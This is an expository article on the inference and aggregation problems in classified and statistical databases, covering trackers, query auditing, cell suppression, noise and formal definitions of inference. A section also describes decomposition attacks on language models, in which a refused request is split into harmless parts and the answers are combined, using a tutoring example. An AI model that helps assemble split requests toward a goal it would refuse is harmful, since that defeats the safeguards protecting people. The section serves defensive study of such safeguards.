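# The inference and aggregation problem in databases and harmful requests to AI split into harmless parts

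## Harmless pieces that add up to something forbidden

The staff directory of an intelligence agency is the traditional example of what computer security researchers call the aggregation problem. Each entry, a name and a telephone number, is unclassified, but the whole directory is classified. From the 1970s to the 1990s, database researchers looked for ways to let people use the entries without obtaining the whole directory, and more generally to stop users from combining permitted answers to learn secrets they were not allowed to see. Language models have since raised a similar problem, because a person can split a request that a model would refuse into parts that each look harmless, then combine the answers.

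Real agencies have long faced the directory version of this problem. In an early CIA memo, an assistant to the agency's executive director sends another agency a copy of the CIA directory, classified Confidential, and warns that the CIA will want it back when a new edition comes out. The assistant adds that liaison staff should just exchange numbers with their counterparts. In a CIA memo of 1975, the agency's liaison officer at the National Security Council describes keeping the directories in a safe with an alarm and never taking them away from it. The officer was still waiting for the new edition and had to call a colleague for a number, but "one can't do that too often". The agency's operator would not give out the numbers of certain employees, so not all the real entries were as harmless as those in the textbook version. In the CIA's *Agency Telephone Directories, July 1982 Edition* (1984),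 the head of physical security asks the training office for a "comprehensive search" for three numbered copies, which turned out to be on another office's list.

### Labels and clearances

Governments grade secrets by the harm their release would do. Under US *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its unauthorized release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A person's clearance is the highest grade they may see.

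A multilevel database applies this scheme in software. Every entry has a secrecy label, every user has a clearance, and the system compares the two whenever a user tries to read an entry. The levels are ordered Unclassified < Confidential < Secret < Top Secret, and a user with clearance *c* may read an entry with label *l* only if *l* ≤ *c*. (Real labels can also name compartments, which limit an entry to people formally admitted to a particular programme.) For each user, the rule divides the database into low data, which that user may see, and high data, which the user may not.

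A system can apply this rule correctly and still reveal classified information. Suppose the directory is stored in such a database with every entry labelled Unclassified. A user with no clearance asks for the first entry, and the system compares the labels and returns it. The same happens with every entry up to the six-thousandth, and by then the user has the whole classified book. The rule compares one entry's label with the user's clearance and doesn't account for how many entries the user already has. The agency could label every entry Confidential, but then people without a clearance couldn't look up the numbers they need to call.

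### Inference and aggregation

Two definitions recur in the database literature. *NCSC Technical Report* 005 (1996), a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes the inference problem as users deducing information classified above the data they can see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection of items has a higher classification than any item in it.

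*Inference and Cover Stories*, an early-1990s paper in a US National Security Agency journal, gives a small example of inference. An organization called XYZ specializes in Russian, and the link between the two is Confidential. Uncleared users see a record that lists XYZ's specialty only as "Language" but gives its real telephone number. The database also has an unclassified phone book, which links numbers to employees, and an unclassified education table, which links employees to their fields of study. An uncleared user can therefore look up XYZ's number, the employees at that number, and what those employees studied. Each lookup is permitted, but together they suggest that XYZ specializes in Russian.

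The user has only a good guess, because a unit might employ Russian graduates for some other reason. Ashby and colleagues note that most inferences come with some uncertainty of this kind. Researchers call such a route from low data to high data an inference channel. The obvious weak point in this channel is the telephone number, which the paper's formal test also identifies. If the database gives uncleared users a false number for XYZ, they can no longer use this route to reach the high data.

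Aggregation does not offer so convenient a repair. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, describe it as the case where releasing a limited part of an information resource is safe and releasing a sufficiently large part may not be. The user has no chain of reasoning to complete, because the collection itself is the secret. If the system withholds one entry out of thousands, the user has lost almost nothing. (Since the late 1980s researchers have separated collections that are secret because they link different items, such as a name and a salary, from collections that are secret because they hold many items of one kind, like the directory.)

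The two problems overlap more than their definitions suggest. Ashby and colleagues ask what an agency is trying to protect when it classifies its phone book. It could be the total number of staff, the strength of each office, or the identity of a few special employees. One hint comes from a card in the CIA's *Historical Staff File* (1961), which covers 37 classified directories from 1953 to 1961, with a note that they showed the agency's organizational components at the time of printing. If the organization chart was the secret, the directory was dangerous because a reader could infer the chart from it. In that case, the aggregation problem was an inference problem in which nobody had written down what the secret was.

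Some classification specialists went further and thought it was a mistake to classify a book whose entries are all harmless. Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared as an article in 1992, starts from a US Department of Energy rule for nuclear secrets, under which nobody may divide classified information so that all the components are unclassified. If a compilation is secret, at least one of its parts must be secret too. And if every part is available to everyone, an adversary can assemble the compilation independently, so locking up the official copy achieves little. Quist also cites a 1982 puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The puzzle is whether the locations of 23 silos, or of 499, should be classified.

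The 2009 order departs from Quist's position, at least in part, by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that deserves protection and that the individual items do not reveal. It does not specify a number of silos. Quist's argument is hard to refute logically, but an agency that followed it would have to classify some of its everyday telephone numbers, and agencies leave such items unclassified because people need them to do their jobs.

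### Why access controls miss it

Ashby and colleagues trace the leak in these examples to the nature of the information and what it means in its setting, and they contrast this with attacks that penetrate a security mechanism. They worry mainly about insiders, authorized users who may see some of the data and ask only for that. Even the more exotic ways of getting data out of a secure computer usually need help from something on the high side, such as a planted program that signals to a low user. An inference needs no such help because it draws only on low data. The high fact doesn't have to be in the database either. The user who followed XYZ's telephone number would have reached the same conclusion if the Confidential record had never existed.

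Network maintenance is another of their examples. A report that one circuit is down is of little use to an attacker, but a list of every circuit that is down on a given day may show that the rest of the network now depends on a single link. Software that compares labels cannot detect this danger, because detecting it requires knowledge of how networks fail.

Users bring a great deal of outside knowledge, which is knowledge that the system neither stores nor observes. Lipton and Wong (1984) noted that most earlier research had dealt with what people could work out from published statistics. They pointed to two further sources, experts who may know of regularities in a population that others have not noticed, and facts about the world that everybody knows. In *Inference Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson describes how a New Zealand journalist used a good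 deal of outside knowledge to identify many officers in the GCSB, the country's signals intelligence service. The journalist went through lists of military and diplomatic personnel and looked for patterns in their postings over the years.

### The same problem with statistics

A parallel line of research began with censuses and medical records. A statistical database lets users see figures about groups but keeps facts about individuals secret. A hospital, for example, may let doctors open a patient's file but show administrators only summaries. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives a short example of how group figures can reveal a fact about one person. Suppose an electrical engineering department has only one woman professor. If someone publishes the total salary of all the professors, *T*, and the total salary of the men, *M*, then her salary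 is *T* − *M*.

Both totals describe groups, so a rule against questions about individuals would allow them. Averages would also reveal her salary. If there are *n* professors with an average salary of *A*, and the men among them average *B*, her salary is *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*. When Anderson wrote the first edition of his textbook, his laboratory had one woman among its full professors, and he notes that two such questions would have revealed her salary. Researchers soon found general methods, called trackers, for combining harmless-looking questions of this kind.

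Statistical disclosure control, the field that grew up around such cases, had one advantage over the work on classified data. Sums and counts are related by exact linear equations, which Denning and Schlorer name as the main cause of the problem, so researchers can calculate which sets of answers reveal a salary. In classified data, no such equation connects a unit's telephone number with its mission.

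### Split requests to a language model

A harmless example shows how this problem can arise with a language model. Suppose a school gives its students a tutoring model and instructs it not to answer the questions on a take-home exam. One question asks for the area enclosed between the parabola *y* = *x*² and the line *y* = *x* + 2. A student pastes the question in, and the model refuses to answer.

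The student then opens three separate conversations. In the first, the student asks where the two graphs cross and gets the answer *x* = −1 and *x* = 2. In the second, the student asks for the area under the line between −1 and 2, which is 7.5. In the third, the student asks for the area under the parabola over the same interval, which is 3. The student subtracts 3 from 7.5 and writes down 4.5, the correct answer to the exam problem.

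Each of these questions is a routine exercise of the kind the tutor is meant to help with. As with the professor's salary, the last step is a subtraction, which the student does on their own paper. The student also had to know how to divide up the problem, which is again outside knowledge. A request divided this way for a harmful goal is a split request. Researchers mostly call the method a decomposition attack, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found it effective against leading models.

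Whether a safeguard can detect a split request depends first on which requests it examines. A stateless safeguard evaluates each request alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that most language model services rely on stateless safeguards, and argue that evaluating single requests more accurately would not solve the problem. In the tutoring case, for example, a student who is honestly revising integrals may ask the second question in exactly the same words, so even a better filter would find nothing in it to flag. Denning and Schlorer made the same distinction for databases in 1983, when they sorted controls into "memoryless" ones and "audit-based" ones, which keep a record of past answers.

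A tutor that remembers past conversations could detect that the three questions concern the same two graphs and the same interval as the exam, but only if it could link the three conversations to one student. Three friends could each ask one question and compare notes afterwards. This is called pooling, where several users or accounts combine their answers out of the system's view. Memory might also lead the tutor to refuse a student who asks all three questions in good faith while working on a similar practice sheet.

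American judges considered pooling before language models existed. In a case that Quist describes, a reporter asked the US Army for readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The district court ordered the release and said that different people could get around the Army's objection by requesting the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have spotted such an attempt "at a very early stage", in effect claiming to have a working stateful safeguard. The district court was not persuaded. An appeals court sided with the Army in 1982, but largely because it deferred to the Army's reading of its own rules, so the decision is weak evidence that the Army could have caught the requesters.

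Database researchers spent more than two decades on problems of this kind. Did they find that a system can control what its users put together, and does their answer apply to language models? They worked with a finite set of tables, labeled entries, and users with names and clearances. The tutoring model had none of these, and the answer 4.5 was not stored anywhere, so no label could protect it.

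## Statistical databases, 1970–1989: query limits and how they failed

Computer scientists first studied the inference problem in statistical databases. In 1970 Lance Hoffman and W. F. Miller published a simple method for assembling a dossier on one person from a database that returned only counts of people. Census offices already knew that their tables could reveal information about individuals, but they could check a table before releasing it. Hoffman and Miller studied systems in which users wrote their own queries and the computer answered immediately.

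Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), illustrate this kind of attack with a hospital database that gives researchers only totals. Suppose a researcher knows Mr X is 42 and works for the ABC company. The researcher asks how many male patients are 42 and work for ABC. If the answer is one, that patient is Mr X. The researcher then asks the same question with one more condition, a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The answer is one if Mr X has the diagnosis and zero if he doesn't.

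The obvious defence is to refuse questions about small groups. The system must also refuse questions about very large groups, because a user could otherwise find one person's salary by subtraction, as with the woman professor. The usual rule sets a limit *k* and, in a database of *N* people, answers only if the group has at least *k* and at most *N* − *k* members. With *N* = 100 and *k* = 10, the system answers questions about groups of 10 to 90 people. The rule is very easy to program and needs no record of earlier questions, because it checks only the size of the group in the current one.

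### Trackers

Jan Schlorer of the University of Ulm showed in 1975 that users could get around the size rule by padding a group that was too small with other people, then subtracting them. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives an example from an imaginary college with 12 employees, where the system refuses queries about groups of fewer than 2 or more than 10. Dodd is the only female computer science professor. A user asks for the total salary of all the women (five people, $90,000), then of the women who are not computer science professors (four people, $75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

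The second group, which the user built from facts about Dodd, is an individual tracker. An attacker who wanted another employee's salary would have to find another one. The main discovery of Denning and colleagues was that a single group can serve for everybody. A general tracker is any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *N* − 2*k* members. Let *C* be a description that fits only the target, and let *q* stand for a total, such as total salary. Then

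*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(All)

The formula works because the two groups it adds together overlap only in the target. Everyone outside *C* belongs to exactly one of them, depending on whether they are in *T*, while the target belongs to both. The sum of the two totals therefore counts the target twice and everyone else once, and subtracting the total for everybody leaves only the target's value. The system would reject a direct query for *q*(All) because the group is too large, but the user can get it by adding *q*(*T*) and *q*(not *T*).

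In a company of 100 people with *k* = 10, a tracker needs between 20 and 80 members. Suppose that *T* has 40, that the target is one of them, and that she earns 72 (all salaries are in thousands). The attacker asks for four totals:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 40 | 2,100 |
| not *T* | 60 | 2,900 |
| *C* or *T* | 40 | 2,100 |
| *C* or not *T* | 61 | 2,972 |

All four groups have between 10 and 90 members, so the system answers every question. The first two totals add up to 5,000, the total for the whole company. The attacker then calculates 2,100 + 2,972 − 5,000 = 72.

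The third question repeats the first because the target was already in *T*, but the attacker doesn't need to know that. If she had been outside *T*, the last two groups would have had 41 and 60 members, and the subtraction would still have given 72. The attacker can also use head counts to check that the description *C* fits only one person, since 40 + 61 − 100 = 1. The margin of 2*k* in the definition leaves room to add a forbidden small group, which has fewer than *k* members, to *T* or its complement without pushing either above *N* − *k*. A slightly different formula recovers the statistics for groups that are too large, and in either case the attacker needs at most six queries.

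Raising *k* blocks some trackers but not all. General trackers exist only while *k* is at most a quarter of *N*, so a limit of 26 would rule them out in the company of 100. But Denning and colleagues found that a pair of groups, one inside the other, serves the same purpose in at most seven queries as long as *k* is at most a third of *N*. Above that, individual trackers usually still exist, even though the system answers questions about fewer than a third of the possible group sizes. It is then a poor source of statistics and still doesn't protect the people in it.

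Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever a database has at least 4*k* people and the system can distinguish at least 2*k* + 1 kinds of people among them, which for *k* = 10 means 21 kinds. The variety that produces trackers also makes a database worth studying. Schlorer had found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in a medical database. He also calculated that often more than 99% of the possible groups would be trackers, assuming that every value in a category is equally common. Real categories are less even, and Denning and colleagues admitted that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. Still, an attacker in the company of 100 needs only a condition that between 20 and 80 people meet, such as "female" in many cases.

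The paper concluded that disclosure is "straightforward and cheap", and that no system can keep individual facts completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user specifies.

A. D. Friedman and Hoffman tried to fix the size rule in 1980 by having the system check the groups that a question implies as well as the group it asks about. For example, if someone asks about women outside computer science, the system would also check the number of women in computer science. Denning and Schlorer objected that a question with several conditions can imply many groups. The system has to check every cell of the table that those conditions define, and if any cell contains only one person, it must withhold the entire table. This takes more work than most rules that withhold whole tables from the start.

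### Keeping a history of queries

The tracker attack works because its groups share most of their members. In the company of 100, the groups of 60 and 61 people differ only by the target. A system could therefore record each user's questions and refuse any new question about a group that shares too many members with an earlier group.

In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton argued that databases need a memory of this kind. An operating system can judge each request to read a file separately, but a database has to consider the answers it has already given the user. Their example is a list of nine political donors. Users can get only the total donations for an industry, a party leaning, a region or a level of favour with the administration. That makes twelve totals, each covering three donors. Anyone who has all twelve can calculate every donation, including the first donor's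 $60,000.

They then worked out how much protection an overlap limit gives. In their model, every answer is the total of exactly *k* people's values, and no two questions may have more than *r* people in common. An attacker who already knows *m* of the values needs at least 1 + (*k* − *m* − 1)/*r* questions to learn a new one. The attacker has to cancel out every unknown person in the first question except the target. Each of those people must appear again in a later question, and each later question can repeat at most *r* of them. With *k* = 10, *r* = 1 and no prior knowledge, disclosure takes at least ten questions. With *r* = 5, it takes at least three.

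Dobkin and colleagues also constructed attacks that come fairly close to these lower bounds. For *k* = 10 and *r* = 1, the attacker needs a database of at least 91 people. The attacker leaves the target aside and arranges 90 others in nine rows of ten. Nine questions ask for the total salary of each row, and ten more ask for the total of each column plus the target. Every question covers ten people, and no two questions share more than one person. The column totals add up to all 90 salaries plus ten times the target's salary, so subtracting the row totals and dividing by ten gives the target's salary. This attack takes 19 questions, compared with the lower bound of ten.

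To carry out this attack, a user must be able to choose the members of each group, which is difficult when the system accepts only descriptions such as "women in the sales department". Adam and Wortmann cite this as a reason to think that attacks using systems of equations are rarer in practice than in theory, because few users have enough outside knowledge to know exactly who is in each group.

Worse, overlap limits made databases useless for honest work. Almost any study of pay needs the totals for all staff, for men and for women. Both smaller groups overlap with the full staff, and once the system has released a figure for the whole database, it has to refuse nearly everything else. Denning and Schlorer concluded that the control had "no practical interest". It also didn't stop users from pooling their answers.

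Query auditing is more precise because the system works out what a user could deduce from all the answers so far and refuses a query only if answering it would reveal somebody's value. Denning and Schlorer credit the idea to the statistician I. P. Fellegi, who did not propose a practical way of doing it. In *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (1982), Chin and Ozsoyoglu presented a practical method for questions about sums, in a program they named the audit expert.

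Suppose a user has asked for the combined salary of Ann and Bob, and then of Bob and Carol. Neither total reveals anyone's salary, but if the user also gets the total for Ann and Carol, they can work out all three. Adding the first and third totals, subtracting the second, and halving the result gives Ann's salary. The audit expert keeps a grid with a column for each person. Each answered question adds a row, with a 1 for everyone in the group and a 0 for everyone else. Before it answers a new question, the program adds the new row and simplifies the grid as one would solve simultaneous equations. If this produces a row with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the answer would reveal that person's salary, and the program refuses. In the tracker attack on the company of 100, it would give the totals for the groups of 40 and 60 and refuse the total for the group of 61.

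The audit expert stops users from calculating an exact value from sums, while everyone else still gets exact answers. However, the computing time for each new question grows with the square of the number of people in the database, so ten times as many people means a hundred times as much work. Denning and Schlorer thought it might be practical for small databases. Chin and two colleagues found in 1984 that the work grew only in proportion to the number of people if users asked for sums over ranges of consecutive records, at least until the number of questions reached the number of people. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, a later paper, found the audit expert efficient enough for large databases too, but only in a static mode, not in the live use its inventors intended.

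The audit expert had other gaps. It would release the total for a group of two, and either person could then subtract their own salary to learn the other's. It didn't prevent close estimates of individual values. The answers a user received depended on the order of the questions, and finding the set of answers that would release the most information is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could work in real situations, because the system could not account for several users pooling their answers, but they thought it was too early to give up on it.

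Two other proposals went further in tracking users. Chin and Ozsoyoglu designed a framework to record what each group of users knew, including what they had learned outside the system. As far as Adam and Wortmann knew in 1989, nobody had built all of it. In 1983 M. McLeish suggested that a system should look for sequences of questions that were statistically typical of an attack, instead of trying to prove that a particular answer would disclose something. This would have resembled fraud detection, but the study was preliminary and did not address the computing time or storage required.

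### Suppressing table cells

Statistical offices had an older method, which was to leave cells of their tables blank so that readers couldn't identify individuals. According to a 1971 book that Adam and Wortmann quote, the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors in 1963. The list had more than two dozen categories, subdivided by specialty and area, and readers could identify individual doctors from it.

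A statistical office that blanks a sensitive cell has to blank others too, because readers can work out the missing number from the totals. Denning and Schlorer use a table of 165 people with four rows and five columns, in which one cell contains a single person. The total for its column is 38 and the other cells in the column are 7, 27 and 3, so the missing number is 1. If the office blanks a second cell in the same column, readers can still recover the 1 from the row, where the total is 40 and the other cells are 6, 2, 8 and 23. If it also blanks a third cell, in that row, readers can recover the second cell from its row and the third from its column, and then the original. The office therefore has to blank a fourth cell, at the remaining corner of the rectangle. In a table with three dimensions, it would have to blank eight cells to hide one.

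The blanks can overlap, so the number of blanked cells is not always that high, but it is often large. In a hospital table that Adam and Wortmann work through, four of the 24 cells contain a single patient, and protecting them means blanking 14. Business statistics need still more blanks, because even in a cell that covers several firms, one firm may account for nearly all the sales, which makes the cell's total a good estimate of that firm's sales. The Census Bureau's rule for economic data treats a cell as sensitive if *n* or fewer firms make up more than a certain percentage of its total, and the bureau usually keeps *n* and the percentage secret.

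Finding the smallest safe set of blanks takes a lot of computation, so offices do it in advance, for tables they have already decided to publish. This works for a census, whose data don't change. But a hospital database changes all the time, so a set of blanks that is safe one week may not be safe the next. If users can combine conditions freely with "or" and "not", the system may have to withhold whole tables.

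In a related method, partitioning, the administrator permanently sorts people into small blocks of at least two, and the system answers queries only about whole blocks. Users can combine queries to isolate a block, but never a single person. However, real databases contain many one-person blocks, and merging them with neighbouring blocks destroys information. In a 1986 attempt by Ozsoyoglu and J. Chung, the loss could reach 52%. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed filling up the blocks with fictitious people, but this distorted the averages.

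### Adding noise

All of these controls either give the true answer or refuse. The alternative is to give everybody an answer that is slightly wrong.

In 1980 Denning proposed that a system should calculate each statistic from a random sample of the group. If the system includes each member with a probability of 90% and scales the result up to compensate, a count of 100 people will typically be off by about 3, or 3%, and a count of 10,000 by about 33, or 0.3%. Researchers who study large groups hardly notice these errors. But the tracker attack depends on the difference between a group of 60 and a group of 61, and each of those counts is now typically off by two or three. The method takes very little computation, since the system only has to skip some records.

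Attackers can respond by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Denning's method counters this by drawing the same sample whenever a question is repeated word for word. But an equivalent question worded differently gets a new sample. By Adam and Wortmann's formula, averaging the answers to about 27 wordings would reduce the standard deviation of a count of 61 people from 2.6 to 0.5, which is small enough for a difference of one person to begin to show.

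L. L. Beck's method, also from 1980, adds random error that is much harder to average away. The error comes in several layers, some of which change only after many questions, so successive answers share most of their error. With nine layers, and settings that make a count about as inaccurate as in the sampling example, the attacker would need 3⁹ = 19,683 questions to get the same precision. Each further layer triples the number of questions but adds only a little to the error. However, users find the method difficult to understand, and it always gives a count of exactly zero for an empty group. A user who asks how many 42-year-old men at ABC have schizophrenia can therefore learn for certain that none do.

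A third option is to add the noise to the data itself. J. F. Traub and colleagues proposed in 1984 that the system should alter each salary once and use the altered figure from then on, so that an attacker would learn nothing more by repeating a question. An error of $3,000 hides a salary of $15,000 reasonably well but leaves one of $150,000 nearly exposed, so they also suggested making the noise proportional to the salary. N. E. Matloff showed in 1986 that researchers who select people by their altered values get systematically wrong results. When the noise varies as much as the data, the apparent relationship between two quantities can be half its true strength.

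A method that S. L. Warner invented in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects avoids this bias for yes-or-no facts. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, of whom 20 are addicted to drugs, and the system flips each patient's entry with a probability of 20%. On average, 16 of the 20 addicts keep their "yes" and 16 of the 80 other patients acquire one, which makes 32. A researcher who knows the flipping rate can estimate the true number: (32 − 20) ÷ 0.6 = 20. But a "yes" in any one patient's record proves little, because half of the patients with a "yes" are not addicts. Differential privacy, which dates from the 2000s, quantifies this kind of deniability. As applied to databases in the 1980s, Warner's method could protect only one such fact about each patient.

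Statistical offices also rounded their figures, often to multiples of five. Rounding is simple, but users can bypass it with trackers under some conditions, and it produces tables that don't add up. In Denning and Schlorer's table of 165 people, the rounded entries in one column sum to 35, but the rounded total is 40. They report that users often react badly to such contradictions. Adam and Wortmann did not consider rounding effective by itself.

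### The assessments of 1983 and 1989

By 1983 researchers were more optimistic. Denning and Schlorer recalled that until the late 1970s almost every study had reached a negative conclusion. Each control seemed easy to get around, too restrictive, or impossible to run. They now saw controls that could keep both the disclosure risk and the loss of information acceptable at a reasonable cost. Their optimism came partly from new methods and partly from a weaker standard of security. The tracker paper had called a database secure only if no disclosure was possible, whereas Denning and Schlorer were content with "an acceptable level of security for many applications".

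Their preferred scheme combined several weak controls. The first refused an entire table if it had too many cells for the number of people in the database. In their tests of this rule on data from 27 databases, the risk of identifying someone was about 1% when the average cell held about 17 people. The scheme also included a size limit and some noise. They recommended keeping a log of queries to see whether anybody was trying to get restricted data, which would allow the other controls to be looser. They also suggested letting users join conditions only with "and", because the system could then safely release more cells, and more accurate ones, which users could add up themselves. They compared the controls for security, loss of information and cost, but warned that some of their ratings were speculative.

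Adam and Wortmann made a fuller comparison six years later. Their ratings for the main methods were roughly as follows:

| Control | Can users learn an exact value? | Cost to honest users | Computing per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Yes | High loss of harmless statistics | Low |
| Overlap limit | Yes, unless the system severely limits the number of queries | Very high loss | Very high in large databases |
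| Query auditing (sums) | No | Moderate loss | Very high in large databases |
| Cell suppression | No | Moderate loss | None |
| Random samples | No | Low loss, inconsistent answers | Low |
| Beck's layered noise | No | Low loss, inconsistent answers | Moderate |
| Fixed noise in salaries | No | Nothing withheld, but serious bias | Very low |

The later methods were weaker than the column on exact values suggests. Adam and Wortmann found no method that prevented both exact disclosure and good estimates, and none that combined high security, rich information and low cost in every kind of database. For constantly changing databases that answer queries live, they favoured adding noise, preferably combined with other controls. Auditing and partitioning needed more study before anyone could use them there.

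Adam and Wortmann also described a threat that most earlier work had not considered. M. A. Palley and J. S. Simonoff had shown in 1987 how a user could ask for average salaries for some 300 random combinations of characteristics, fit an equation to the answers, and use it to estimate a figure that the system had withheld. The method needs a reasonably strong link between salary and the facts that the system gives out freely, but it doesn't need a tracker or overlapping groups. Adam and Wortmann pointed out that nobody had properly investigated how accurate these estimates were. The attack uses the same kind of pattern that researchers consult a statistical database to find, so a system cannot block it without also blocking their research.

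The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius had argued in 1977 that "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics", and Adam and Wortmann agreed. They adopted his more modest aim of statistical disclosure control, under which a user gets an estimate and must ask many independent questions to make it precise. The administrator would decide how many, based on how sensitive the data were.

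## Multilevel databases, 1983–1991: defining what can be inferred

The secret in a statistical database is a fact about one person, usually a number, which attackers can calculate from other results. In a military database, any entry may be secret, such as the destination of a flight, the name of a contractor or the existence of a project. Adding noise doesn't help, because an airlift planner needs the exact destination. The US Air Force Studies Board published a report on multilevel databases in 1983. Thuraisingham's *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* describes the research on inference as part of a wider Defense Department programme on such systems. Researchers first had to define what it means to infer one fact from others.

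*The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* (Chen, 2005) illustrates the difficulty with two stories from Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician on the Manhattan Project. When Ulam learned that he was going to New Mexico, he borrowed a guidebook to the state from a library. On the slip at the back he found the signatures of colleagues who had been disappearing to secret war jobs, and he realized where they had gone. About a month after reaching Los Alamos, he wrote to an astronomer friend and mentioned seeing the star Canopus on the horizon. He gave no location, but he later realized that Canopus is not visible north of the 38th parallel and that an astronomer could have worked out his latitude.

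The best explanation for the signatures was that Ulam's colleagues were in New Mexico, but he had no proof. He also needed to know the right state beforehand, or he would have had to look through every guidebook in the library. A censor would have needed to know some astronomy to see anything wrong with the letter.

Military records raise the same difficulty. At a 1991 workshop, Victoria Ashby of the MITRE Corporation described her study of the guides that tell officials how to classify information (Burns 1993, in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*). She had found that individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan that determined them was classified. Someone who watches enough shipments can start to guess the plan, though it cannot be calculated from an equation. A MITRE list from 1990 contains seven ways people infer things, only one of them statistical. The others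 include analogy, rules of thumb, and inferring from "John lives in Boston" that somebody called John exists.

### Sets of known and permitted facts

In 1986 Dorothy Denning, one of the discoverers of the general tracker, proposed a definition that uses only sets. As Ashby and colleagues explain it, the definition divides the data, for each user, into a VISIBLE set that the user may read and an INVISIBLE set that the user may not. A third set, KNOWN, holds every data item the user knows, whether from earlier queries or from outside knowledge. There is an inference problem if the user knows anything in the INVISIBLE set:

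INVISIBLE ∩ KNOWN ≠ ∅

Suppose a laboratory has eight projects, and the link between an engineer, Lee, and Lee's project is high data. If an uncleared user knows Lee's project, that link belongs to both sets. The definition applies however the user found out, so it covers guesswork like Ulam's as well as strict proof. However, the system has no access to the contents of KNOWN, so it can't apply the test. The definition also doesn't cover a user who is 90% sure, and it does count a user who heard about Lee's project in a bar, even though the database revealed nothing.

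Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition of the inference problem in 1984 that doesn't require the system to know anything about individual users. They write *x* → *y* if *y* can be inferred from *x*. Every fact implies itself, and if *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z*. For each secrecy level *L*, they define *E*(*L*) as the set of all answers labeled *L* or below. A set is inferentially closed if it contains everything that can be inferred from its members, and the database has an inference problem if *E*(*L*) is not closed.

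For example, suppose two unclassified entries show that Lee works in Building 4 and that everyone in Building 4 works on a project called Heron. Together they imply that Lee works on Heron. If that conclusion is Secret, it lies outside *E*(Unclassified), so the set is not closed. The administrator can close it by raising the label on either entry or by declassifying the conclusion.

This definition also covers users of the same level who pool what they have seen. Because *E*(*L*) contains everything that anyone at that level may see, the test treats those users as a single person who has seen all of it. The drawback is that the administrator may have to withhold an entry from users who have never looked at the other data needed for the inference.

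Goguen and Meseguer didn't choose any particular rules of inference. Their arrow could stand for formal logic, statistics or something else. Chen notes that they also left out information from outside the database and had no measure of how hard an inference is to make. They pointed out that, for most interesting systems of rules, deciding whether a fact follows from a set of facts is at best semidecidable. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if none does. A security officer mainly wants to know that there is no proof, and while the program is still running, the officer can't tell whether it is about to find one.

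Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, filled one of these gaps by choosing formal logic. Under the paper's policy, a user may read an item only if the user has a high enough clearance and the item reveals nothing forbidden when combined with earlier answers and knowledge of the outside world. The second condition fails if a chain of formulas ends in one that is too secret for the user, and each formula in the chain is either already available at the user's level or follows from earlier ones.

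The policy defines security partly by what the database has already released, which has some odd results. In one example, names and salaries are secret only in combination. Once the system has released a name to uncleared users, the matching salary becomes secret, and vice versa. The first uncleared user to ask therefore determines which of the two all the others can see. And because only a complete chain of deduction counts as a violation, an uncleared user could be nearly certain which project is Lee's without violating the policy.

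### Measuring how much a fact gives away

Denning and Matthew Morgenstern tried to capture such near-certainty in 1986 with a measure from information theory. In this theory, the uncertainty of a fact *y*, written *H*(*y*), is a number of bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If Lee is equally likely to work on any of the eight projects, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle it. Denning and Morgenstern measured how much of this uncertainty disappears when a user learns *x*:

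INFER(*x* → *y*) = (*H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* given *x*)) / *H*(*y*)

If an unclassified phone book shows that Lee works in a building with only two projects, both equally likely, 1 bit remains. INFER is then (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Other cases work out as follows:

| What the user can conclude about Lee's project | Bits left | INFER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3 | 0 |
| One of four, equally likely | 2 | 0.33 |
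| One of two, equally likely | 1 | 0.67 |
| One of two, with odds of 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| The exact project | 0 | 1 |

The measure makes inference a matter of degree rather than yes or no, which suits most real cases better. It gives the share of the uncertainty that has been removed, which is easy to mistake for the user's chance of being right. If a laboratory has 1,024 projects and the facts narrow them to two, INFER is 0.9, yet a guess will still be wrong half the time. If a laboratory has only two projects, a user who has learned nothing has the same even chance, and INFER is 0.

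Denning and Morgenstern raised two serious objections to their own measure. The first is that the value of *H*(*y* given *x*) is difficult, and often impossible, to find. The figure of 1 bit for Lee is correct only if the user has no reason to think one of the two projects more likely. A user who once saw Lee carrying a propeller might think one much more likely, and the administrator would have no way of knowing. Thuraisingham complained in 1987 that definitions of this type lacked a suitable formal account of uncertainty.

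They also object that the measure ignores how hard an inference is to make. With few exceptions, an encrypted message determines its original text, because a reader could try every possible key until one worked. That leaves no uncertainty, so INFER is 1 and the measure rates the encrypted message as no safer than the original, even though in practice nobody could try all the keys of a good cipher.

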